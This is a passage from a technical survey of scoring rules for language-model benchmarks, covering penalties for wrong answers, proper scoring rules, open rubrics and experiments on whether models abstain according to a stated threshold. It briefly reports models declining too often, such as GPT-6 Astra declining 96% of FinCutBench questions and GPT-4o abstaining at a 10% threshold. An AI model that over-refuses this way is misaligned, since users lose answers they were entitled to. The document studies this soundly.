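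When wrong answers are penalized, scores can depend on willingness to guess as well as knowledge. VoxEU's *Precision versus bias* explains that when a blind guess is worth zero on average, a student who doesn't mind risk guesses whenever one option looks best, while a risk-averse student guesses only when fairly sure. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports an experiment using practice questions from SAT history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

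Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that the gender gap in skipped questions shrank after Chile removed penalties from its national entrance exam. Gaps in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Riukula (2023), in *Gender differences in multiple-choice questions and the risk of losing points*, found that women in a Finnish economics course omitted more questions than men and lost points as a result. But *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, a field experiment with more than 500 students at a Spanish university, found that penalties did not harm women. The evidence that penalties lead some candidates to omit too many questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that these omissions always change their results much.

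*On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* proves that penalties and rewards create the same incentives only for risk-neutral candidates. With L = 3, a right and a wrong answer are four points apart under penalties and one point apart under rewards, so a cautious candidate may skip more questions under penalties. A field experiment in the same paper suggests that risk aversion explains why the two rules produce different results.

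A language model has no personal stake in its exam results, and a small comparison by Kalai and colleagues found similar scores with either wording. But a model can still decline too often, as GPT-6 Astra did on FinCutBench, and a penalty then lowers its score for caution as well as for ignorance. The College Board saw mixing the two as a defect because colleges want to know what a candidate has learned. Users of an answering system depend on both its knowledge and its decisions about when to answer, so a benchmark has good reason to score both.

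### Rewarding an honest probability

Testers can instead ask the system to state a probability q that its answer is right, and score q. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse one.

The best-known example is the Brier score, a loss of (c − q)² for each answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected loss is

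p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. This result depends on squaring the difference between c and q. If the loss were the absolute difference instead, a system with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected loss of 0.7 − 0.4q, which it would minimize by claiming certainty (q = 1).

The logarithmic score is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence has about four times the Brier loss of one given with 50% confidence, and nearly seven times the logarithmic loss. At 100% confidence, the logarithmic loss for a wrong answer is infinite.

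In the running example, the average Brier loss is 0.187. If every answer had a confidence of 0.60, the system would be perfectly calibrated and the loss would be 0.24. The Brier score can therefore differ between two systems that get the same result on a calibration check. Terven and colleagues caution that a better Brier score may therefore come from better discrimination instead of better calibration.

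The Brier loss shares one gap with calibration error: it is zero for a system that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

### From thresholds to the Brier score

Averaging the threshold scores closes this gap and shows how proper scoring rules relate to declining. We start with a single question:

1. At threshold t, answering earns c − t and abstaining earns 0.
2. The system answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t. It therefore answers at every threshold from 0 up to q and declines at the rest.
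3. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each, gives ∫₀^q (c − t) dt = cq − q²/2.
4. Because c is either 0 or 1, c² = c, and the result equals

[c − (c − q)²] / 2.

The average is half the difference between correctness and the Brier loss. A system that honestly reports a probability p of being correct has an expected score of p²/2, so the average rewards accuracy as well as honesty about confidence. The system that is always wrong and states 0% now scores zero.

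The table applies the formula to the ten candidate answers of the running example with different stated confidences.

| Stated confidence | Correctness | Brier loss | Average over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the running example | 0.6 | 0.187 | 0.207 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.180 |
| 1.00 for every answer | 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 0.02 if right, 0.01 if wrong | 0.6 | 0.576 | 0.012 |
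| 0 for every answer | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 |

The system in the fourth row ranks its answers perfectly, so its AUROC would be 1. It still scores close to zero because its confidence is so low that it declines everything at any threshold above 2%. The average over thresholds suits systems that must act on their stated probabilities, but it underrates a system whose operator can set the threshold by testing.

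Rescaling the score changes how much weight each threshold gets in the average. The penalty version of the score is (c − t)/(1 − t), so averaging it gives a threshold of 0.9 ten times the weight of a threshold of 0. A right answer with confidence q scores q, and a wrong one scores q + ln(1 − q). This rule is still proper, but a wrong answer with 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points instead of 0.49. A weight of 1/[t(1 − t)] gives the logarithmic score, apart from a term that depends only on whether the answer is right. Moon cites work by Schervish and by Ehm and colleagues for the general result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores.

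Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore means choosing which stakes matter. With equal weights, a use that needs only a 10% chance of being right counts as much as one that needs 90%. Few products serve both, so a narrower range of thresholds may describe a given product better. Terven and colleagues, for example, average over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85.

### One penalty, a sweep or a stated rule

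Benchmark designers who want to score the decision to answer must also decide how many penalties to use and whether to reveal them.

| Method | Who chooses the stakes | How a developer could game it | What a leaderboard shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed penalty | The designers | Tune how often the model declines to suit that penalty | One ranking, for users with similar stakes |
| Sweep over penalties | The reader, after the test | Advertise only the penalty at which its model leads | A ranking for each penalty, from the same replies |
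| Open rubric | The designers, who state them in the question | Train the model to decline whenever a prompt mentions a penalty | Scores for replies given under each stated rule |

A fixed penalty is the simplest to publish, and AA-Omniscience uses one, but it favours models whose caution happens to match the penalty. Ravikumar illustrates this by re-scoring the original SimpleQA results with penalties of 1 and 2. In the table below, the column for t = 0.25 and the last column are calculated from the same published figures. Scores are in points per 100 questions.

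| Model | t = 0 (accuracy) | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.67 | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 26.7 | −5.4 | −53.5 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 17.9 | −22.6 | −83.4 | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 16.9 | −7.2 | −43.3 | 44% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | −0.7 | −13.6 | −32.9 | 23% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | −1.4 | −14.5 | −34.1 | 21% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

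At t = 0.67, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks above o1-preview, which gets far more questions right, because Claude 3 Sonnet answers only a quarter of the questions and o1-preview answers nine in ten. Neither is worth consulting at that threshold. A model beats the baseline only at thresholds below the percentage in the last column, and many readers will find that percentage more useful than the ranking.

A sweep covers every possible scoring of the three outcomes, provided that a wrong answer never scores more than an abstention and a right answer scores more than both. Ravikumar shows that any such rule amounts to a single threshold,

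t = (abstention − wrong) / (right − wrong).

Scores of 4, 1 and −2 for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, for instance, create the same incentive as 1, 0 and −1.

Combining the sweep into one number raises the problem of weights again. When scores are averaged over t = 0.5 and t = 0.67, Claude 3 Haiku ranks above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the penalty scale (−24.3 versus −25.3) but below it on the c − t scale (−9.3 versus −9.0). A leaderboard that publishes an average should therefore specify the scale.

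A sweep also re-scores replies that the models gave without knowing the penalty. o1-preview might have declined far more often if it had been told that errors lose 2 points. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics for this reason. With an open rubric, the test-taker knows how errors and abstentions are scored. For a penalty of 1, the prompt could say that right answers receive 1 point and wrong answers −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, the prompt tells the model to make its best guess.

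Kalai and colleagues want to add these instructions to existing benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests rarely reach the leaderboards that developers care about. They compared scoring methods by checking which ones would favour their answer-twice check. These are the average scores without and with the check:

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
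|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check. But the second column shows that a penalty of 1 favours the check even if the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the rule removes the loss in accuracy, but only because the check picks the better of two replies and never declines when the model is prompted to guess. The experiment is good evidence for penalising errors but weaker evidence for stating the penalty, because the case for stating it depends on whether models adjust to the stated number.

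Results under an open rubric can also mislead. Moon shows that naming abstention as a permitted reply can by itself raise the abstention rate, so a high rate at one stated penalty is not evidence that the penalty affected the model's behavior. To show such an effect, a leaderboard would need to publish results at several penalties, with otherwise identical prompts.

### Ravikumar's four changes

In September 2026, Ravikumar combined several of these ideas into a proposal for benchmarks. He proposes scoring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately and publishing the abstention rate next to accuracy. The scores would cover the full range of thresholds and leave out policy refusals, which safety tests already measure.

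The third is to group questions by whether declining is the right reply. No model in the test can answer some questions, such as a request for the current time in a named town when the model has no clock or search tool. Graders can already mark these. It is much harder to establish whether a question lies beyond a particular model's knowledge, and Ravikumar leaves this as an open problem. In the meantime, he would group questions by subject or difficulty.

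The fourth change is to require a calibration measure, preferably a strictly proper score such as Brier. Ravikumar would apply it only to the answers a model gives and would not use it to rank models. It is meant to check whether the model's confidence is accurate enough to support its decisions. A model that answers only easy questions will look well calibrated for that reason alone, so he warns against comparing these figures between models with different coverage.

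Ravikumar also asks for an audit of which users receive the abstentions. A model may decline medical questions in Swahili more often than in English because it is less accurate in Swahili, in which case declining is appropriate. But if it would answer the questions equally well in both languages, declining more often in Swahili gives Swahili speakers worse service for no gain in reliability. Abstention rates alone can't distinguish these cases, so he recommends also comparing the share of given answers that are correct, on questions of similar difficulty.

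Benchmark maintainers could publish the new figures alongside accuracy at first and rank models by them later. The scoring works best if models have a fixed way to signal that they are abstaining. This may put openly released models at a disadvantage, because companies can train their own models to use the signal, while testers usually run openly released models with a standard prompt.

These changes are easier to defend than Ravikumar's claim that they are necessary. He acknowledges that developers have improved abstention through training without them, and says he would withdraw the claim if training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark. The top score on AA-Omniscience has also risen sharply under a single fixed penalty. This suggests that progress is possible without all four changes, though it doesn't show that the penalty caused the improvement.

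### Replies that are not simply right or wrong

All of these rules assume one short answer per question. Ravikumar limits his proposal to such questions and calls long answers its main open problem. In their formal analysis, Kalai and colleagues count a reply as an error if it contains any falsehood. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the biography has only a 36% chance of being entirely correct, so with a penalty of 1, writing nothing would be the best choice.

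An alternative is to score each claim separately. The biography would then earn 20 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 18 points on average, and the system would do best to leave out any claim below the threshold. However, it could also add trivial claims for extra points. Averaging over the claims prevents this but favours a reply with a single safe claim. Designers could draw up a list of facts that a good reply should contain and mark each one right, wrong or missing, with a further penalty for false claims outside the list. That takes much more work per question and does not deal with linked errors, for example when a system describes the wrong person and gets all 20 claims wrong.

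Hedged answers work well with proper scoring rules if the doubt is expressed as a number. Averaged over thresholds, a right answer earns 0.50 with 95% confidence and 0.46 with 70%, while a wrong answer loses 0.45 with 95% confidence and 0.25 with 70%. Expressing real doubt therefore lowers the score slightly when the answer is right and reduces the loss by much more when it is wrong. If the doubt is expressed in a phrase such as "I would guess", someone has to decide what probability it conveys.

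Under a proper score, giving an answer with an honest probability, however low, is never worse than withholding it, because the expected score, p²/2, is never below zero. This is reasonable if users read the probability and apply their own threshold. If they ignore it, a plain penalty for wrong answers better reflects the harm of an error.

For partly right answers, c can be between 0 and 1, and the system should answer when its expected credit is above t. A reply that earns half credit gains 0.25 points at t = 0.25 and loses 0.25 at t = 0.75, so vague answers are no longer safe when the stakes are high. AA-Omniscience gives such replies 0, which is simpler but lets the system be vague without losing points.

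On a question that nobody can answer, any penalty for wrong answers makes declining score better than inventing an answer. But an abstention earns the same whether the system has identified a false premise or just lacks the facts. Designers can reward the more useful reply by counting a correct explanation of why the question has no answer as a right answer, worth 1 point. They should then publish separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions, because a test with many unanswerable questions favours a system that declines by habit.

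Wrong reference answers raise the effective threshold. If a share w of the reference answers is wrong at random, a system with a probability p of being right gets credit with a probability of only about p(1 − w). It should therefore answer only if

p > t / (1 − w).

If 6.5% of the reference answers are wrong, as in MMLU, a nominal confidence threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.96. The problem is worse with the logarithmic score, because one wrong reference gives an infinite loss to a model that was certain and right. Exact text matching has a similar effect when it rejects valid answers that are missing from the reference list, a problem Terven and colleagues acknowledge in their own grading. Ravikumar says his proposal requires clean references and recommends MMLU-Redux, which has new labels for 5,700 MMLU questions.

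### Where plain accuracy is still useful

Some tasks have an error penalty close to zero. If a programmer runs automated tests on every software patch before using it, a patch that fails is only slightly worse than no patch, so a model that attempts everything is the most useful. The same applies when someone asks for several ideas and can easily discard the bad ones.

Accuracy is also the better measure of what a system knows, for the reason the College Board gave for the SAT. If the tester tells every model to guess, differences in caution no longer affect the result the way they did in the SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Researchers who want to know whether a new training method has added knowledge need this comparison more than a net score.

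Accuracy also allows comparison with years of older results, and wrong reference answers distort it much less than they distort a score with a high penalty. It is the t = 0 result in a sweep, so designers who add penalties can keep it. When they measure it, though, they need to tell the models to guess, because otherwise accuracy also depends on how often each model declines.

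## Whether models follow a penalty stated in the prompt

If a model follows the scoring rule in an open rubric and its confidence is accurate, it should decline more questions as the penalty rises. Its average score should never fall below that of a system that declines everything. In the tests so far, leading commercial models usually decline more often when the penalty is higher, but not often enough. Small open models react strongly to being offered "I abstain" as a reply and hardly at all to the size of the penalty.

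### Four commercial models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They asked each question without a scoring rule, and again with rules for thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. For thresholds above zero, the prompt included the credit for abstaining and an instruction to abstain if the model's chance of being right was below the threshold. The model therefore didn't have to work out the threshold from a penalty.

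They also ran every condition with the answer-twice check, which compares two replies from the same model. The scores without the check average the same two replies, so a lucky first reply could not bias the comparison.

The check lowered accuracy for all four models when the prompt stated no rule, but it raised every model's average score at every penalty when the prompt stated the rule. Kalai and colleagues used each company's default settings and did not adjust for cost, so they caution against treating the results as a controlled comparison between the models.

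Moon quotes the scores at the two highest penalties alongside his own results. Without the check, those scores are all negative. The last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Average score, L = 3 | Average score, L = 9 | Most answers that can have been right at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 77% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 80% |

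Declining every question scores 0, so each model would have scored higher at both penalties by never answering. If a is the share of given answers that are right, the average score at L = 9 is coverage × (10a − 9). For a given negative score, a is highest when coverage is 100%, so the last column uses that coverage to give upper limits on a. The prompt asked for at least a 90% chance of being right, but no model was right on more than 80% of the questions it answered.

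These negative scores also make the check's gains at L = 3 and L = 9 less impressive, because when the average answer loses points, even withholding answers at random raises the score. The gains at L = 1 are better evidence that the check is more likely to withhold wrong answers than correct ones. All four models already scored above zero there, so random withholding would have lowered their scores.

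All but one of the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence. But a model could also estimate its chances of being right reasonably well and fail to compare that estimate with the threshold, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the scores alone.

### An "I abstain" line and a higher threshold

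In November 2026, Moon published a study designed to separate them. He argues that a model needs three things to benefit from following a stated threshold:

- Abstention has to be an available reply.
- The model has to apply the threshold to a probability of being right.
- The model has to have a usable estimate of that probability, and use it.

An instruction that lists abstention as a possible reply provides only the first, so Moon varied the instruction and the threshold separately. He tested four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of later training, for a total of 12 saved versions, or checkpoints. The main comparison used 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and half from PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure subjects.

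Moon stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' words. In half the conditions, he also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of questions declined by the 12 checkpoints on average, by two of their final versions, and by two of the other open models he tested.

| Model | Extra line | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
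| Average of 12 | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of 12 | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 | No | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 |
| OLMo 3 | Yes | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 | No | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Tulu 3 | Yes | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 | No | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

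A model that already declines 93% of the questions has little room to decline more, but the rate also did not rise without the line, where there was plenty of room. Four other models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, declined between 38% and 66% of the questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

A flat rate can also be consistent with the rule. If a model estimates that nearly all its answers have less than a 50% chance of being right, it should decline nearly all the questions at every threshold from 0.5 up. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5, and when Moon made it guess on those 483, it was right 32% of the time. Such a model may be following the rule but underestimating the chance that its better answers are right. Moon shows that better estimates were available. With a confidence score calibrated on the same set of questions, the 12 checkpoints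 would have answered 46% of them on average at t = 0.5, and 71% of those answers would have been right.

Decisions on individual questions fit the rule less well. If the stated threshold does not change a model's estimate of its chances, a model following the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of the questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 did it on 40%. These figures do not measure exactly how often the models broke the rule, because the stated threshold might have influenced their estimates and small differences between prompts can change a reply at random.

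Other changes of wording at t = 0.75 also affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. Stating the rule as a penalty of 3 points gave 24% abstention, and two paraphrases of the threshold gave 35% and 10%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, without stating a threshold, gave 55%.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

Moon tested whether the models can apply a threshold when they don't have to estimate anything. For 50 questions, he showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was right (from 20% to 95%), and gave the scoring rule. The model then chose between giving the answer and abstaining.

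If the prompt states a probability of 80%, a model that follows the rule answers at t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.9. It should abstain under both thresholds at 40% and answer under both at 95%. Moon measured how much less likely the models were to answer at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.5 for probabilities of 60% to 85%, where the right decision changes. He then subtracted the same difference for probabilities of 20%, 40% and 95%, where it stays the same. The result is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold.

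The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually instead of switching at the threshold can score well below 1, but Moon calculated a score of 0.22 even for one gentle slope. OLMo 3's final version was equally likely to answer and abstain at a stated probability of 0.55 when the threshold was 0.5, and at only 0.68 when the threshold was 0.9.

Some models did better when Moon gave them only the numbers, without the question and answer. The average rose to 0.18, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51. Difficulty comparing two numbers therefore explains only part of the result. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability, so the test does not fully isolate how those families use the threshold.

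Success in this test does not guarantee the right behaviour elsewhere. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 with their own answers shown, but when they had to estimate their chances themselves, a higher threshold barely changed how often they declined.

Moon, an independent researcher, is the study's only author. He fixed his main hypotheses before the main run and had the plan timestamped externally before grading, but some outputs, including those of the supplied-probability test, already existed by then, and he did not preregister the plan publicly. The 12 checkpoints are not independent, since each family contributes three and some families share training methods. The language model that graded the replies agreed with hand-checked labels on 97% of a random sample of 240. The effect of the extra line is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain it. The study does not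 show whether the effect would be as large in the most capable models available, because the largest model it tested had 32 billion parameters.

### Other tests of stated stakes

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested models at much higher penalties. Using their framework, RiskEval, they told each model the penalty for a wrong answer, up to 100 points, and recorded whether it answered or abstained. The confidence threshold for answering is about 0.91 at a penalty of 10 and about 0.99 at a penalty of 100. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, took Humanity's Last Exam and got most questions wrong. They kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose.

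Wang and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence, so each decision to answer or abstain can be compared with the one that confidence implied. At penalties of 10 or more, the two agreed in 12% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano, for example, stated an average confidence of 51% but still answered most of the time. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

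Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often put their uncertainty into words but don't act on it. The second claim is well supported, but the first is doubtful for Humanity's Last Exam, where the models' stated confidence exceeded their share of right answers by 47 to 85 points. Their decisions on that test did not follow even this inflated confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence a model states may differ from whatever internal signal it uses to decide.

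Moon also summarises *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu et al., 2025), which gave models multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. Frontier models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but their choices did not maximise the expected reward. They chose better when the researchers posed only the decision, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value. This resembles Moon's finding that some models do better with the numbers alone than with the full task.

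In *Causal Evidence That Language Models Use Confidence to Drive Behaviour*, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) gave models a confidence threshold for answering. Large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but their abstentions didn't match it exactly. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%, so models can also err by abstaining too often. In one model, they found that confidence has a causal effect on abstention. This is evidence that confidence and decisions are not completely separate, although a model can use its confidence and still apply the wrong threshold.

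In *I-CALM*, Zong and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and the penalty for an error. The reward had a much larger effect on which questions the models answered. This seems to conflict with Moon's results, because the threshold in his prompts is the reward for abstaining, and raising it changed little. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. That would also fit GPT-5-mini's behaviour on SimpleQA, where it nearly stopped declining to answer when the prompt gave credit only for right answers.

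### Why frontier and small models appear to differ

Model size is one likely reason. In all three families where Moon tested a larger and a smaller model with a supplied probability, the larger one responded more to the threshold. The score rose from 0.01 to 0.25 between the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of OLMo 2, and from 0.15 to 0.46 between the 8-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen3. In one of the few cases where a model beat the always-abstain baseline at t = 0.75, the larger OLMo 2 scored 0.33. Yet it abstained 40% of the time at t = 0.5 and 37% at t = 0.9, so it did not get that score by abstaining more as the threshold rose.

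Another reason is that the questions were much harder for the small models. Moon asked the four final versions 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, and they got only 6% to 11% right when no rule was stated. A model that weak should decline nearly every question at both 0.75 and 0.9, so it has almost nothing to gain by adjusting to the threshold. Only OLMo 3 came close to declining that many.

| Model | Declined at t = 0.75 | Declined at t = 0.9 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
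|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 88% | 86% | −0.36 | −1.17 |
| Tulu 3 | 24% | 22% | −1.95 | −6.17 |
| SmolLM3 | 18% | 20% | −2.27 | −6.65 |
| OLMo 2 | 11% | 12% | −2.47 | −7.33 |

OLMo 3 scored higher at L = 9 than Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, even though all 24 answers it gave at t = 0.75 were wrong. It lost fewer points because it answered so few questions. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different questions and graders, but it illustrates why a score under one penalty is poor evidence of how a model decides whether to answer.

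RiskEval complicates the explanation based on size, because its models included recent commercial ones and they hardly reacted to penalties. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions with no rule stated, yet it answered almost everything on Humanity's Last Exam under heavy penalties. One possible reason is that a model can reason its way to some answer on an exam problem but not on a question about an obscure fact. That would fit AbstentionBench's finding that training for reasoning reduced abstention. The prompts also differed, and Moon's results indicate that this can matter a lot. No study in this group gave frontier and small models the same questions, prompts and grader, so these studies can't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

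The results differ more on which way models respond to the penalty than on whether they respond enough. At t = 0.75, both Kalai and colleagues' frontier models and nearly all of Moon's small ones scored below the always-abstain baseline. These tests don't cover the commercial models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which declined 96% of the FinCutBench questions, might fail in the opposite way by declining too often when the penalty is low.

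### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator who knows the penalty can apply it outside the model, by having the model answer every question and using ordinary software to withhold the answers whose confidence scores are too low.

When the answers and their scores are fixed before the threshold is applied, coverage cannot rise with the threshold, because every answer scoring above 0.9 also scores above 0.75. When the threshold is in the prompt, changing it changes the model's input, and the model produces a new reply that may reverse its earlier decision to answer or abstain.

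This guarantees only that coverage moves in the right direction. The points earned depend on whether the confidence scores are accurate. Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to their models' stated confidence and got these results on Humanity's Last Exam. The results are averages over penalties of 10 or more, scaled to offset the size of the penalty, and abstaining still earns 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, software decides |
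|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

All ten models improved but still scored below zero. The software applied the rule correctly, but the models' stated confidence was too high, so it let through too many wrong answers. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, largely because it stated lower confidence.

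Moon therefore recalibrated the scores first. He used P(True) scores, which come from showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is right. From questions with known answers, he estimated how often answers with a given P(True) were right, requiring that a higher raw score never lead to a lower estimate. He compared this method with the prompt containing the "I abstain" line, again averaging over the 12 checkpoints. The gain is a method's score minus the score from always abstaining, when each abstention earns t.

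| Threshold | Method | Answered | Right among answers | Gain over always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | External threshold | 46% | 71% | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | 0.008 |
| 0.75 | External threshold | 17% | 82% | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | External threshold | 4% | 89% | 0.001 |

The external threshold was clearly better at t = 0.5, mainly because it answered more questions. When Moon compared the same number of answers from each method, he found no clear difference in how well the questions were selected. At t = 0.75, the difference in gain was too small to be reliable. Both methods were also far from the best possible gain, which was 0.237 at t = 0.5 and 0.119 at t = 0.75. A system would achieve this by answering exactly the questions it would get right.

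### A threshold that failed on new questions

In that comparison, the recalibration and test questions came from the same set. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the external threshold answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75. It scored lower than always abstaining, and 0.071 below the "I abstain" line.

Recalibration uses one set of questions to estimate how often answers with a given raw score are right, and that estimate can be wrong for another set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers with a raw score of 0.95 are right 80% of the time on TriviaQA and 55% of the time on PopQA. After recalibration on TriviaQA, the software treats each such answer as 80% likely to be right and accepts it at t = 0.75. On PopQA, with L = 3, each one then earns 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.8 points on average. The scores may still rank right answers above wrong ones within PopQA, but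 the raw-score cut-off is too low.

In the opposite direction, recalibrating on PopQA made the system too cautious on TriviaQA. Its estimates of being correct were too low, so it withheld more answers than necessary, but it still beat the "I abstain" line by 0.104 at t = 0.5. An operator who must calibrate on one kind of question and answer another therefore takes less risk by calibrating on the kind where high scores are less reliable.

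The method also needs an extra query for every answer to get P(True), and questions with known answers for recalibration. For OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, 100 such questions were too few to beat always abstaining, but 200 were enough. Skipping recalibration was much worse, with a score of −0.89 on the same scale.

### Moon's training trials

Moon also tested whether training could teach a model to follow the threshold in the prompt. He fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 2,276 trivia questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model learned to answer when its recalibrated P(True) was above the stated threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. When the prompt gave no rule or told it never to abstain, it learned to answer every time.

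The trained model answered 31% of the test questions at t = 0.5. It should have answered more at t = 0.3, a lower threshold it had not seen in training, but it answered only 17%. At t = 0.75, also unseen, it answered 1% and did no better than always abstaining. The training data may partly explain these results, because only 3.3% of the examples at t = 0.9 called for an answer. In effect, the model learned to apply a threshold only at t = 0.5 and to decline almost everything at t = 0.9.

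A second version, trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, behaved more sensibly. It answered 64% of the questions at t = 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it scored better than always abstaining at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. It still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, mostly because its decisions did not match the external threshold closely enough. A model could follow the rule and still fail this test if it estimated its chances of being right differently. This version also had 50% more training examples and was trained only once, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

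Neither version was robust to a small change of wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised coverage at t = 0.75 from 1% to about 93% in the first version. With the same addition, the second version also went back to answering 93% of the questions.

The method did better in a single trial on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.054 to 0.088 after training at two thresholds. Moon therefore claims only that his method did not reliably teach OLMo 3 to follow a threshold, not that training cannot teach a model to do so.

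## Training models to decline

Stating a penalty in the prompt often has little effect on when a model declines. A developer can instead build the penalty into training, so that the model declines more often even when the prompt doesn't mention a score.

### From a score to a training signal

Most of the methods below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. For each training question, it works as follows:

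1. Sample a group of replies from the model, often between 8 and 32.
2. Give each reply a reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reply's reward.
4. Adjust the model so that replies above the average become more likely and replies below it become less likely.

Suppose a group of four contains one right answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers.

| Reply | Reward of 1 or 0 | Relative to average | Reward with a penalty of 1 | Relative to average |
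|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |

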